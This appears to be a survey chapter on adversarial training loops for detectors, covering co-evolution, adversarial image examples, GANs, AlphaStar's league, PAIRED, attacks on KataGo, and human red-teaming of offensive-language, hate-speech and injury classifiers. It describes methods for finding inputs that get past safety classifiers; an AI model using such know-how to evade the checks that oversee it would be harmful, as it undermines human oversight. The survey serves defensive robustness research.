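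Cartlidge sees a serious drawback in the hall of fame: it keeps growing while the current population stays the same size, so current opponents matter less and less. If a program draws opponents evenly from 25 current players and all stored champions, and adds one champion per generation, current players supply half the contests after 25 generations but only a tenth after 225. The test is then almost fixed, and the population can get stuck again as Hillis's first one did. Cartlidge describes a variant by Olsson (2001) that slows the hall's growth by admitting a player only if it beats every current opponent and every champion stored on the other side. Developers who use replay, as Yu and colleagues do in DACE, must also choose how much of each round to give to old cases.

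Rosin and Belew also changed how players earn points. Under competitive fitness sharing, each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the players that beat it. Suppose a sorting network passes five easy tests, each of which nine networks pass. It earns 5 × 1/9, or 0.56 points. A network that passes only one test, which no other network passes, earns a full point. The rule protects unusual abilities that selection by a simple count of wins would eliminate.

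This form of sharing would do little for most generator-detector loops, because they have only one detector. If four attacks fool it, each earns a quarter of a point, whether or not they use the same trick. An older form divides the reward among similar players instead. If three of the four attacks share a trick, they earn a third of a point each and the fourth earns a full point. This would counteract the imbalance that Tava's success-only reward creates. However, Cartlidge notes that the method is sensitive to how similar two attacks must be to count as one, which someone has to decide. Embedding distance would be the obvious measure for text, but it has the weaknesses already described.

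*Learning lessons from the common cold* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2002) applies an idea from biology to the problem of disengagement. A parasite that kills its host quickly has nowhere left to live, so natural selection can favour milder parasites. The paper's method therefore gives a test less than the full reward if it defeats almost every opponent. This helped in a simple model, and results on sorting networks suggested it might also help in practical problems. Hallucination Self-Play uses a more abrupt version, in which a claim that the detector never catches earns nothing.

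Co-evolution can also settle into a balance that looks like success. In Cartlidge's example, one population generates coin tosses and another predicts them. The ideal predictor guesses heads and tails equally often and is right half the time. But if half the predictors always say heads and the other half always say tails, the population is also right half the time, although an opponent could easily defeat any one of them. In 2004, Cartlidge knew of no technique designed for this problem.

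### Image classifiers that weaken the attack

In the 2010s, researchers found they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture's pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The changed picture keeps its original label, so a program can produce hard examples in bulk without a separate step to check their labels.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the attack cheap enough to use throughout training. Their method calculates, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the classifier's loss. It then moves every pixel a small fixed distance in the harmful direction:

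changed pixel = original pixel + ε × (+1 or −1, whichever raises the loss)

ε limits how much an attack can change any pixel. On a test of handwritten digits, a classifier with ordinary training got 89.4 percent of the attacked pictures wrong. A similar classifier trained on both ordinary and attacked pictures got 17.9 percent wrong.

A low error rate on these pictures can be misleading. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues examined Inception v3, a large image classifier that other researchers had trained against a similar one-step attack. The attack could change a pixel by up to a sixteenth of its range. Tramèr and colleagues found that the training had made harmful changes within that limit harder for the attack to find, rather than removing them as it should have.

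The one-step attack looks at the slope of the loss at the original picture and assumes that the slope continues in the same direction. Training had made the loss curve sharply around each picture, so the slope there was a poor guide to what lay a little further away. The attack moved in the wrong direction and failed, although damaging changes of the same size still existed. Tramèr and colleagues found such changes by calculating the slope on a different classifier and applying the result to the trained one. They call this outcome a degenerate minimum, and *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) writes it as an inequality:

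loss on the picture that the training attack finds ≪ highest loss on any picture within the limit

In successful training, both quantities are close to zero, while in the degenerate case only the left side is. Developers who measure only the left side can't tell the two outcomes apart.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed training on attacked pictures made for several other classifiers that do not change, so that the classifier in training can't weaken the attacks by distorting its own loss. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead made the attack stronger by using many small steps and recalculating the slope of the loss at each one. Their classifiers still labelled about 89 percent of attacked digits correctly, but only about 46 percent of attacked pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. *Target Training Does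 Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) described adversarial training as one of the few defences that researchers had not defeated, but with the drawback that the developer has to know the kind of attack in advance.

A text detector can reach a similar false success without distorted slopes. Most of the attacks from Tava's co-trained run came to share a four-word opening, so a detector trained on them could learn to flag those words. It would then catch nearly everything the generator wrote but miss the same requests with a different opening. For text, the remedy from Tramèr and colleagues would mean adding attacks from generators trained against other detectors. RADAR applies the same reasoning to evaluation by testing its detector on fakes from an unseen generator.

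### Generators that repeat and discriminators that forget

In generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the generator turns random numbers into pictures. The detector, called a discriminator, receives a mix of these pictures and real photographs and learns to tell them apart. The generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. The labels are always right because each picture's source is known.

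Mode collapse happens despite these perfect labels. Suppose the real pictures show the ten digits, and the generator happens to produce convincing 1s before any other digit. It scores better by producing only 1s than by attempting an 8. The discriminator eventually starts rating 1s as less likely to be real, and the generator switches to 7s, then perhaps back to 1s. It never has to produce all ten digits, because the discriminator scores each picture separately, and a picture of a 1 looks no less real when the previous hundred also showed 1s.

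*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) describes one remedy for generators that produce near-copies, which is to let the discriminator compare the pictures in a batch with one another. The discriminator can then recognize a batch of near-copies as generated, because real photographs vary more. A text loop could do the same if the detector, or a separate judge, compared groups of generated cases with groups of real ones. That would require a collection of real unwanted text, which detector developers often lack.

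In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016), Shrivastava and colleagues used a similar pair of networks to make artificial training pictures more realistic. A graphics program drew human eyes looking in known directions, so every picture came with an exact label. The generator, called a refiner, then altered the pictures until a discriminator took them for real. To prevent the refiner from changing the direction of gaze, its loss had a second term:

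refiner's loss = penalty for looking artificial + λ × difference from the original picture

A larger λ keeps the refined picture closer to the original, which protects the label but makes the picture somewhat less realistic. The penalty Ilin and colleagues used does not protect labels, because it keeps the generator close to its previous version rather than to a seed with a known label. A distance penalty is also less reliable for text, because inserting "not" into a sentence can reverse its meaning, while slightly changing every pixel of an eye does not change the direction of its gaze.

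Shrivastava and colleagues also dealt with forgetting in the discriminator. A discriminator trained only on the refiner's latest pictures can lose the ability to recognise older defects, which the refiner can then reintroduce. The researchers therefore kept a buffer of earlier refined pictures. Half of the refined pictures in each training batch came from the buffer and half from the current refiner. After each step, new pictures replaced randomly chosen ones in the buffer. The direct effect of the buffer is to help the discriminator keep recognising older defects. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) describes it as a way to avoid mode collapse, but a refiner can still produce monotonous pictures while the discriminator trains on old ones.

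The buffer's share of each batch stays at one half, so it does not crowd out current cases, unlike the hall of fame in Cartlidge's criticism. However, random replacement eventually discards most old pictures, including any that showed a rare defect.

### A league of opponents

Self-play is especially prone to cycling in the strategy game StarCraft II. A rushed attack can beat a player who is still building an economy, a solid defence can stop the rush, and a player with a strong economy can outlast the defender. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes training a program called AlphaStar against a league of opponents to deal with the cycling.

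The league has three kinds of player. Main agents train to beat everyone. Main exploiters train only to beat the current main agents, so an exploiter can rely on a single trick that would lose to most other players. League exploiters look for strategies that work against the league as a whole. The program regularly saves copies of all of them as future opponents. It also periodically resets exploiters to a starting point learned from human games, so they look for new weaknesses instead of refining old ones.

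About half of a main agent's games are against saved players, and the program chooses these opponents according to how often the agent beats them:

weight of an opponent = (1 − the agent's win rate against it)²

If the agent beats three opponents in 90, 50 and 20 percent of games, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so they receive about 1, 28 and 71 percent of these games. An opponent that the agent always beats receives none until a later version of the agent starts losing to it. Another 35 percent of games are ordinary self-play, and the rest are against past exploiters and old versions that the agent can no longer beat. This sampling is more selective than a hall of fame that samples evenly, and the proportion of games against current players does not shrink as the league grows.

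AlphaStar reached a rank above 99.8 percent of active human players. Its design is close to what a controller needs because it separates players meant to be good at everything from players that only look for weaknesses. But its weighting toward difficult opponents is safe partly because the game determines who won. In a text loop, the same weighting would favour mislabeled prompts, as do other rules that select for errors.

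### Rewarding the gap between two solvers

A generator that earns a reward whenever a learner fails has an easy way to succeed, which is to set impossible tasks. If it designs mazes, it can wall off the exit. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a method called PAIRED that removes this incentive by adding a second learner. The learner that the researchers want to improve is called the protagonist, and the second is called the antagonist. The generator's reward is their difference, known as regret:

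reward = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

If the antagonist and the protagonist both score 0 in a maze without an exit, the generator's reward is 0. The reward is also 0 if both score 1 in an easy maze. If the antagonist scores 0.9 and the protagonist 0.2, the reward is 0.7, and the maze must be solvable because the antagonist has largely solved it. As the protagonist learns to handle simple mazes, the generator has to design harder ones to keep earning a reward.

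In experiments, PAIRED's agents learned more complex behaviour than agents trained on random environments or against a generator rewarded simply for making the agent fail. They also did better in difficult environments they had not trained in. PAIRED also has a theoretical result about what happens if training reaches an equilibrium.

An invented example shows how regret might work for detectors. A generator writes a disguised attack, which the detector in training flags with 30 percent probability and a second detector flags with 80 percent probability. The reward is the difference, 0.5. If the generator instead writes a harmless prompt and labels it "harmful", both detectors might give it a 1 percent chance of being harmful. The reward is then 0, so the second detector acts as a label gate by preventing the generator from being rewarded for the wrong label.

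This protection depends on the second detector being accurate. If it flags the harmless, mislabeled prompt with a probability of 60 percent, that prompt earns 0.59, more than the real attack. Regret also gives no reward for an attack that both detectors miss, so the loop can't find their shared blind spots. Autodata's comparison of a strong and a weak model has the same limitation.

### Go programs against newly trained adversaries

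KataGo is a freely available Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself. With a moderate amount of search, it is far stronger than any human player. This makes it a good test of whether a long self-play loop with a reliable judge removes a program's blind spots.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's neural network for its output in any position but could not access the network's parameters. The researchers started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo so that it had a chance to learn, and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

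The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, which let the adversary end the game. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained the adversary again. The new adversary exploited a different weakness with what is known as the cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a ring of connected stones and does not detect that the adversary is about to capture it.

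Win rates against KataGo depend on how much it searches, which researchers measure in visits per move, roughly the number of positions it considers. The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7 percent when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. Against the original KataGo, the adversary still won 72 percent of games at 10 million visits. Human experts could learn the attack and beat several Go programs with it.

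KataGo easily beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the three form a circle like A, B and C in the earlier example. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research had suggested such circles become rarer as players improve. Their result is a clear counterexample in a game where self-play had produced superhuman strength.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had begun the first in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions that contained a cyclic group. This share was 0.08 percent at first and later rose to a few tenths of a percent. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new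 program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network.

All three defended programs lost to newly trained adversaries. The table shows how often the adversary won.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move by the program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo from 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo from December 2023, trained on special positions | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
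| The same program | New attack without a cyclic group | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo from May 2024, trained on more such positions | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program | New adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same program | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a vision transformer | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

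The nine rounds provided some protection. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained adversary won only 4 percent of games, compared with 97 percent for the original attack on the undefended KataGo. But the defended program remained easy to beat with less search. At 512 visits, the separate adversary won 81 percent of games. Its training had used less than 5 percent of the computing power that went into the defended program, compared with 26 percent for the last adversary from the nine rounds.

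These losses happened because what KataGo had learned did not extend to new variations of the attack, not because it had forgotten earlier ones. The training data in each round still included games from all earlier rounds, and with at least 16 visits per move, each version of KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. In one test, at 256 visits, each new version quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the latest adversary. The later adversaries mostly changed the size and position of the ring or the stones inside it. To a person, these are minor variations of one trick, and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them.

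Attack success within the loop was also a poor guide to progress. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat, which made those versions look robust. But the adversary from round nine beat every version, including those three, even with a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. When a generator stops succeeding against a detector, developers should therefore try a new generator before concluding that the detector has improved. Tseng and colleagues did this by starting a separate adversary from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and by not training it against the intermediate versions of KataGo.

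The transformer's defeat rules out KataGo's type of network as the sole cause. The transformer lost 2.5 percent of its games at 512 visits even to the original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that faces only opponents that play as it does may never encounter certain positions, but they did not test this directly. They suggest methods that keep a varied population of players, such as AlphaStar's league, but did not try them.

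The attackers could query the defended network as often as they liked, which many real attackers can't do. The newest KataGo network tested was from May 2024, so the results don't show whether later versions still have the weakness. The results apply only partly to text detectors, because a detector faces a much wider range of inputs than a Go program and can't search ahead for the consequences of its answer.

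The computing power needed to find new attacks limited the number of rounds. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of different attacks might make a Go program robust. Language models can write new attacks on a text detector with far less computing power, but a large batch may still contain only a few distinct tricks.

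## Experiments with people writing the difficult cases

Before language models could write convincing attacks, researchers paid people to write them. A person took the generator's place, saw how the current detector classified each attempt, and tried to write a case it would misclassify. The researchers then retrained the detector on the collected cases and asked for new attacks. Both the cases and the labels came from outside the loop. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used models much weaker than today's, but several had controls that the newer loops lack.

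### Attacks on detectors of offensive language

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) began with a detector built on BERT, an early pretrained language model, and trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Online workers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the detector marked as safe. They supplied 1,000 such messages in each of three rounds. Other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages under the same instructions, but without a detector to beat. For training and testing, the team added nine safe messages from friendly chats for every offensive one.

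| Detector trained on | F1 on Wikipedia comments | F1 on ordinary offensive messages | F1 on attacks from all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Plus 3,000 ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Plus 3,000 attacks | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original detector scored zero by design, because every attack had to fool it. A fairer comparison uses only the attacks from round three. On these, a detector trained on the 1,000 attacks from round one scored 32.1, while one trained on all 3,000 ordinary messages scored 13.7. The round-three attackers were not trying to fool either detector, so what the first one learned from the early attacks carried over to later ones.

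Training on the attacks also led to more false alarms. On the Wikipedia comments, the detector caught 86 percent of offensive comments, up from 82 percent, but only 71 percent of its flags were correct, down from 85 percent. The workers had only tried to get offensive messages past the detector, and nobody wrote harmless messages that looked offensive.

As the detector improved, the workers found it harder to fool. Their average score, out of five, fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. These scores measured progress only on single messages. When Dinan and colleagues then let the workers reply within a conversation, the average rose to 2.89 against the best detector so far. For example, when one speaker says that she loves to read, the reply "reading the menu doesnt count" is an insult, although the words are harmless on their own.

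Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, asked twenty trained annotators to write both hateful entries that a detector would miss and harmless ones that it would flag. They wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds, and other annotators checked the labels. From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits of existing ones that reversed the label, for instance by replacing an insulted group with "the local council".

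| Round | Harmless entries flagged as hate | Hateful entries missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.6% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 23.7% | 31.7% |

The overall error rate fell from 54.7 to 27.7 percent, but the miss rate stopped improving after round two, partly because the annotators wrote more implicit hate. Implicit hate rose from 15 percent of the hateful entries in round two to 29 percent in round four, and the detectors missed nearly half of it. The annotators had also become more skilled, so the detectors may have improved somewhat even though the miss rate stayed flat.

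Later rounds also added little on the team's own tests. On the round-four test set, the last detector in the loop had an F1 of 76.0, while a detector trained only on the second round, the first to include the edited pairs, had 74.9.

On HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short test cases, accuracy rose from 60 percent for the original detector to 95 percent for the last one. After the first round, the detector classified 91 percent of the hateful cases correctly but only 67 percent of the harmless ones, compared with 95 and 93 percent for the last detector. The edited pairs probably account for much of the improvement on harmless text, but the team did not test a detector trained without them. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the test is not fully independent, since their round-two instructions to annotators covered many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests. They also had no group of annotators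 writing without a detector, so the study can't separate the benefit of attacking the detector from the benefit of training on 41,255 carefully labelled entries.

The experiment also showed that human-written examples can become repetitive. In the second round, several annotators reused sentence templates and changed only the group under attack, partly to cover many groups and partly because the templates kept working. The detector could learn such templates easily, and the team banned them.

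### Apparent errors and confirmed ones

When a model disagrees with the person who wrote an example to fool it, the writer may be wrong. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) measured how often other people agreed that the model was wrong. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The detector in Hallucination Self-Play makes a similar judgement.

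A worker received a passage and a target label, wrote a claim to fit that label, and saw the model's prediction. If the prediction differed from the target label, at least two other workers checked the claim. The first round targeted BERT, and the next two targeted groups of RoBERTa models, which are stronger relatives of BERT. The three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples.

| Round | Claims on which the model disagreed with the writer | Claims on which checkers confirmed the model's error | Apparent errors not confirmed |
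|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 51% |

About half of the apparent errors in the later rounds were not confirmed when checked, even though people had written every claim. As the model improves, real errors become rarer, and mistaken or debatable labels make up more of what remains. A label gate therefore becomes more important in later rounds, whoever writes the cases.

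Checking the entries also becomes harder, because careful people can disagree about realistic hard cases. In the third and fourth rounds of the hate-speech study, annotators based their entries on real posts, and the entries contained more implicit hate. Agreement between annotators fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

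Nie and colleagues also replaced half of an ordinary training set with the same number of adversarial examples. Accuracy on claims from the three adversarial rounds rose by 15 to 28 points, and accuracy on two ordinary test sets changed by no more than half a point. However, the adversarial examples used longer passages from different sources, so some of the gain may come from training on the kinds of passage that appear in the test.

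### When difficult cases make a model worse elsewhere

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues removed that problem by randomly assigning writers to three groups. The experiment had only one round, in which the 741 writers saw passages from the same collection, wrote five questions about each and marked the answers in the text. One group tried to fool the model BERT, a second tried to fool another model, ELECTRA, and a third had no model to fool.

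The team made one training set from the BERT group's questions that had fooled the model and another from a random sample of all the group's questions. A third set came from the writers who worked without a model. All three sets had the same number of questions for each passage, about 11,300 in total. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers a RoBERTa model gave after training on each set, calculated from the published results.

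| Training questions | Three adversarial test sets | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random sample from the same writers | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Writers with no model to fool | 24.3 | 43.9 |

Training on questions that people wrote to fool a model improved results on other adversarial tests. But keeping only the questions that succeeded brought no further gain on those tests and lowered the average score on the 12 other datasets by almost five points. Adding the successful questions to 23,100 existing ones also lowered that average, from 46.6 to 42.2, while adding the random sample instead raised it to 47.0. These results suggest that a controller that trains a detector only on its misses could do similar harm, although they come from question answering and not from a detector.

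Kaushik and colleagues point to a shift in the kinds of question asked. In one held-out set of 1,130 questions, 148 of those by ordinary writers began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. The model was probably good at dates, so the writers avoided them. This was a sensible response to their bonus, but it caused the training data to drift.

Wrong answers may be a further cause. The team paid the bonus as soon as the model's answer differed from the writer's, and had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions. Roughly 13,600 of 50,000 questions fooled BERT. Nobody has measured how many questions had a wrong answer marked, but if 5 percent of all the questions did, and each counted as fooling the model, they would make up 18 percent of the successful questions and only 5 percent of a random sample.

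*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) seems to suggest the opposite. The team ran 20 rounds of natural language inference on only ten passages so that the model could improve quickly. One group of writers worked without a model, one attacked a fixed model, and one attacked a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 claims per round. Researchers wrote a separate test of about 1,000 claims on the same passages without using a model.

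Training on ordinary claims produced the most accurate model for the first four rounds, but then lost its lead. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the changing target made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary claims. It reached 84.4 percent accuracy, compared with 93.2 percent for people. Training on attacks also helped a different model, ALBERT, which scored 83.1 percent after training on ordinary claims, 84.6 percent with attacks on the fixed model and 85.8 percent with attacks on the changing one. Retraining the target between rounds seems to have added about one percentage point of accuracy.

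The writers who faced the changing model produced more varied claims than the other groups, at least in wording. Their claims contained more distinct word pairs and were less similar to one another. An adversarial claim cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary one, but the model trained on ordinary claims was improving little by the later rounds.

The two studies differ in several ways at once:

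| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Training examples per passage | About 3 | About 700 |
| Label checks | About a fifth of examples | Every example, by at least three people |
| Bonus for the writer | When the model's answer differed | When the model was wrong and checkers agreed with the writer |
| Main test | 12 other datasets | New claims about the same ten passages |

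The number of rounds explains part of the disagreement, because a study of the ten passages that stopped after four rounds would also have favoured ordinary writing. How long such gains can continue is a question for the theory of dynamic benchmarks.

The choice of test explains at least as much. Wallace and colleagues also tried their final models on two test sets with other passages. All three kinds of training gave about the same accuracy there, and so did the model from before the first round. Twenty rounds of attacks had improved coverage of ten passages, with no measurable gain elsewhere. So neither study shows that adversarial writing makes a model more reliable on unfamiliar material. Their results differ on whether it does harm there, and the stricter label checks are a plausible reason why the longer study found none. An experiment that varied only the checks could settle this.

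Diversity of writers is less likely to explain this disagreement, since both studies had more than a hundred writers. It matters more for small teams. When Vidgen and colleagues tested a detector on entries by annotators whose work it had not seen in training, performance dropped substantially. From then on, about half of each test set came from such annotators. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for testing and call the effect negligible, but it looks modest in their figures. A RoBERTa model trained on the adversarial data scored 53.7 percent on the whole test and 49.7 percent on the reserved writers' claims. Without that training, it scored 31.1 and 31.4 percent, so the reserved claims were not harder in themselves. RADAR's test on fakes from an unseen generator is the equivalent precaution for a synthetic loop.

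### The time it takes to find a failure

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, aimed for a detector that would almost never fail. A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and the detector was meant to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors searched for injuries that the detector missed, and the team retrained it on those examples. Some contractors used a tool that marked the words that most influenced the detector's score and suggested replacements.

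The team measured how long contractors needed to find a failure. After adversarial training, the time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Unlike a miss rate, this measure does not depend on a fixed set of test cases, though it depends on the attackers' skill. Companies that offer bug bounties on deployed classifiers collect similar evidence from a wider group of people.

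Doubling the time is a real improvement, but an attacker with half an hour could still expect to succeed, and the result applies only to the kinds of attack the team had trained on. All four versions of the detector that the team compared also wrongly blocked a harmless sentence in which a boy who had already cut himself says that it doesn't hurt and goes on practising.

A few months later, a team member who posts as dmz (2022) published a more critical assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, but fell well short. Failures still turned up in random samples, adversarial training had not made them rarer, and some of the remaining failures were flagrant. Poor training choices could also explain the outcome, so the team did not claim to have shown that the method cannot work. As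 in the question-answering study, results improved against people trying to cause errors but not on ordinary cases.

Redwood's tool helped people write attacks, and Wallace and colleagues suggested giving writers a generative model for the same purpose. Many recent loops have replaced the writers. Cost is an obvious reason, since one round of the randomised question-answering study took seven months and about $50,000. HASTE, ARES and Hallucination Self-Play all use language models to write the difficult cases, with the mixed results described earlier. Their controls compare one way of generating cases with another, so they do not show whether a detector learns as much from a model's attacks as from a person's. Sangfor's guardrail is a compromise in which staff still decide which cases the generator expands.

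## What the mathematics guarantees and where it stops

Most of the experiments ended after a few rounds, so they don't show whether a longer loop would keep improving its detector. Mathematics can settle parts of that question, under assumptions that real loops only partly meet. The most favourable result comes from game theory.

### A game over listed categories

Suppose a controller divides each batch among N listed categories, and the developers train a detector on the batch. The controller's score is the detector's miss rate on that batch, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

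Let v be the miss rate when the controller chooses the hardest possible division and the developers respond with the best detector for it. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some random mixture of detectors misses at most a share v of every category, so the developers can do equally well without knowing the division in advance. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) proves the theorem by having the two sides play repeatedly, which also gives a practical way to find the mixture.

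The controller can play its side with the multiplicative-weights update, a rule that Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace through machine learning, optimisation and game theory. Each category starts with a weight of 1, and its share of the batch is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. After each round, the controller applies this update:

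new weight = old weight × (1 + η × miss rate)

The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights change. With η at 0.5 and the miss rates of 5, 10 and 40 percent from the earlier budget example, the first update gives shares of about 31, 32 and 37 percent. If the miss rates stayed the same for ten rounds, the shares would be 14, 18 and 68 percent. The proportional rule moves the shares almost that far in one step because it uses only the latest miss rates, while the weights accumulate results from every round.

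If the developers train the best possible detector for every batch, the following bound holds for each listed category after T rounds:

average miss rate ≤ v + η + ln N ÷ (η × T)

The term η accounts for the loss from reacting strongly to each round, and the last term accounts for the loss from starting without knowing which categories are hard. Arora and colleagues show that about 4 × ln N ÷ ε² rounds are enough to bring the sum of the two terms down to ε. For ten categories and an ε of 10 percentage points, that is 921 rounds. HASTE ran only ten, for which even the best choice of η guarantees an average miss rate only within 96 points of v, which is almost no guarantee. The bound covers the worst possible sequence of results, so a real loop may do far better, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

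Doubling the list from ten categories to twenty raises the number of rounds by only 30 percent, so developers can use a long list, although each added category needs its own tests. The list should also include categories of harmless text, scored by false-alarm rate instead of miss rate, because otherwise a detector could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

ARES also raises weights by multiplication, but it updates only the components behind a failure and caps each weight, so the bound does not apply to it. The bound further assumes that the controller has the true miss rate of every category in every round. If labels are wrong, the bound applies to the measured rates and does not limit the true ones.

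The formula leaves out any unlisted category, such as D in the budget example, so the detector can miss every example in that category while all the guarantees still hold. The bound also doesn't cover narrowing within a category, because the game represents each category by a single number per detector.

### The average detector and the last one

The guarantee applies to the average over all T detectors. To benefit from it, developers would have to keep every detector and pick one at random for each incoming text. They normally deploy the last one, and rock-paper-scissors shows why it can perform badly.

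Freund and Schapire write rock-paper-scissors as a table of losses, with 1 for a defeat, 0 for a win and ½ for a tie. The same table can describe a detection problem with three kinds of attack, called rock, paper and scissors, and three possible detectors with the same names. The rock detector catches every scissors attack, half of the rock attacks and no paper attacks, and the other two detectors follow the same pattern. In this example, the controller always fills the whole batch with the kind of attack that the latest detector misses most.

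| Round | Attacks in the batch | Best detector for that batch | Misses rock | Misses paper | Misses scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | Scissors | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | Rock | Paper | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | | | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Round 4 repeats round 1. The average miss rate is 50 percent in every category, which is the value v of this game, but each detector misses one kind of attack completely. Slower updates would not help, because the developers still have to choose one of the three. Real detectors may avoid this problem if one model can learn all three defences at once. The theorem holds even if no such model exists, and it doesn't guarantee that the last round will produce one.

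Combining detectors can achieve more than picking one at random. Boosting, which Freund and Schapire derive from the same game, weights individual training cases instead of categories and gives more weight to those that earlier detectors got wrong. If the developers can find, for every possible weighting, a detector that labels clearly more than half of the cases correctly by weight, a combination of such detectors labels every training case correctly. The rock-paper-scissors example fails that condition because each detector misses exactly half of an even mix. Boosting also reproduces wrong labels in the training data, because it treats mislabelled cases like any others.

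### A proof with a perfect fix in every round

*Generative Adversarial Loops* (Oj, Jain and colleagues, 2026) offers a convergence argument that needs no list of categories. Its loop improves algorithms that make AI models run more efficiently. One agent searches for inputs on which the current algorithm fails and adds them to a growing test set. A second agent then rewrites the algorithm until it handles the whole set. The paper calls the first agent the discriminator and the second the generator, which reverses the usual names in a generator-detector loop.

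A system accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible inputs is finite. Each round adds at least one new failure to the test set, and each repair makes the algorithm handle every input in the set. The set cannot grow forever, so the algorithm eventually handles every possible input.

A finite bound on the number of rounds is of little practical use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different texts of just 20 tokens, and the bound is one round for each. The argument holds even if no repair helps with any input outside the test set, but it assumes that the search finds a failure whenever one exists, that the evaluator recognises failures correctly, and that every repair is perfect.

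Oj and colleagues chose a field where the evaluator is unusually reliable. Their algorithms take shortcuts, so the researchers can compare each result with the full model's output and keep only cases that the full model handles well. A detector of harmful prompts has no equivalent full model to check against.

Even there, the repairs were not always perfect. The team ran two full rounds on each of two problems. The first problem concerned compressing a model's working memory of a long text. The original algorithm scored 0.25 out of 1 on the first set of difficult inputs, and the repaired one scored 0.85. The repaired algorithm scored only 0.25 on a second set, and the next repair raised that to 1.00. The other problem concerned texts longer than a model's normal limit. There, the second repair reached only 0.83 on its new set, and the score on the earlier set fell from 1.00 to 0.97.

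The effect on ordinary performance was less steady. On RULER, a standard test of long texts, the average for the memory problem rose from 0.750 to 0.768 with the first repair and fell to 0.758 with the second. Two rounds are too few to show a trend, but the convergence argument does not rule out such a loss, because it covers only the inputs in the growing test set.

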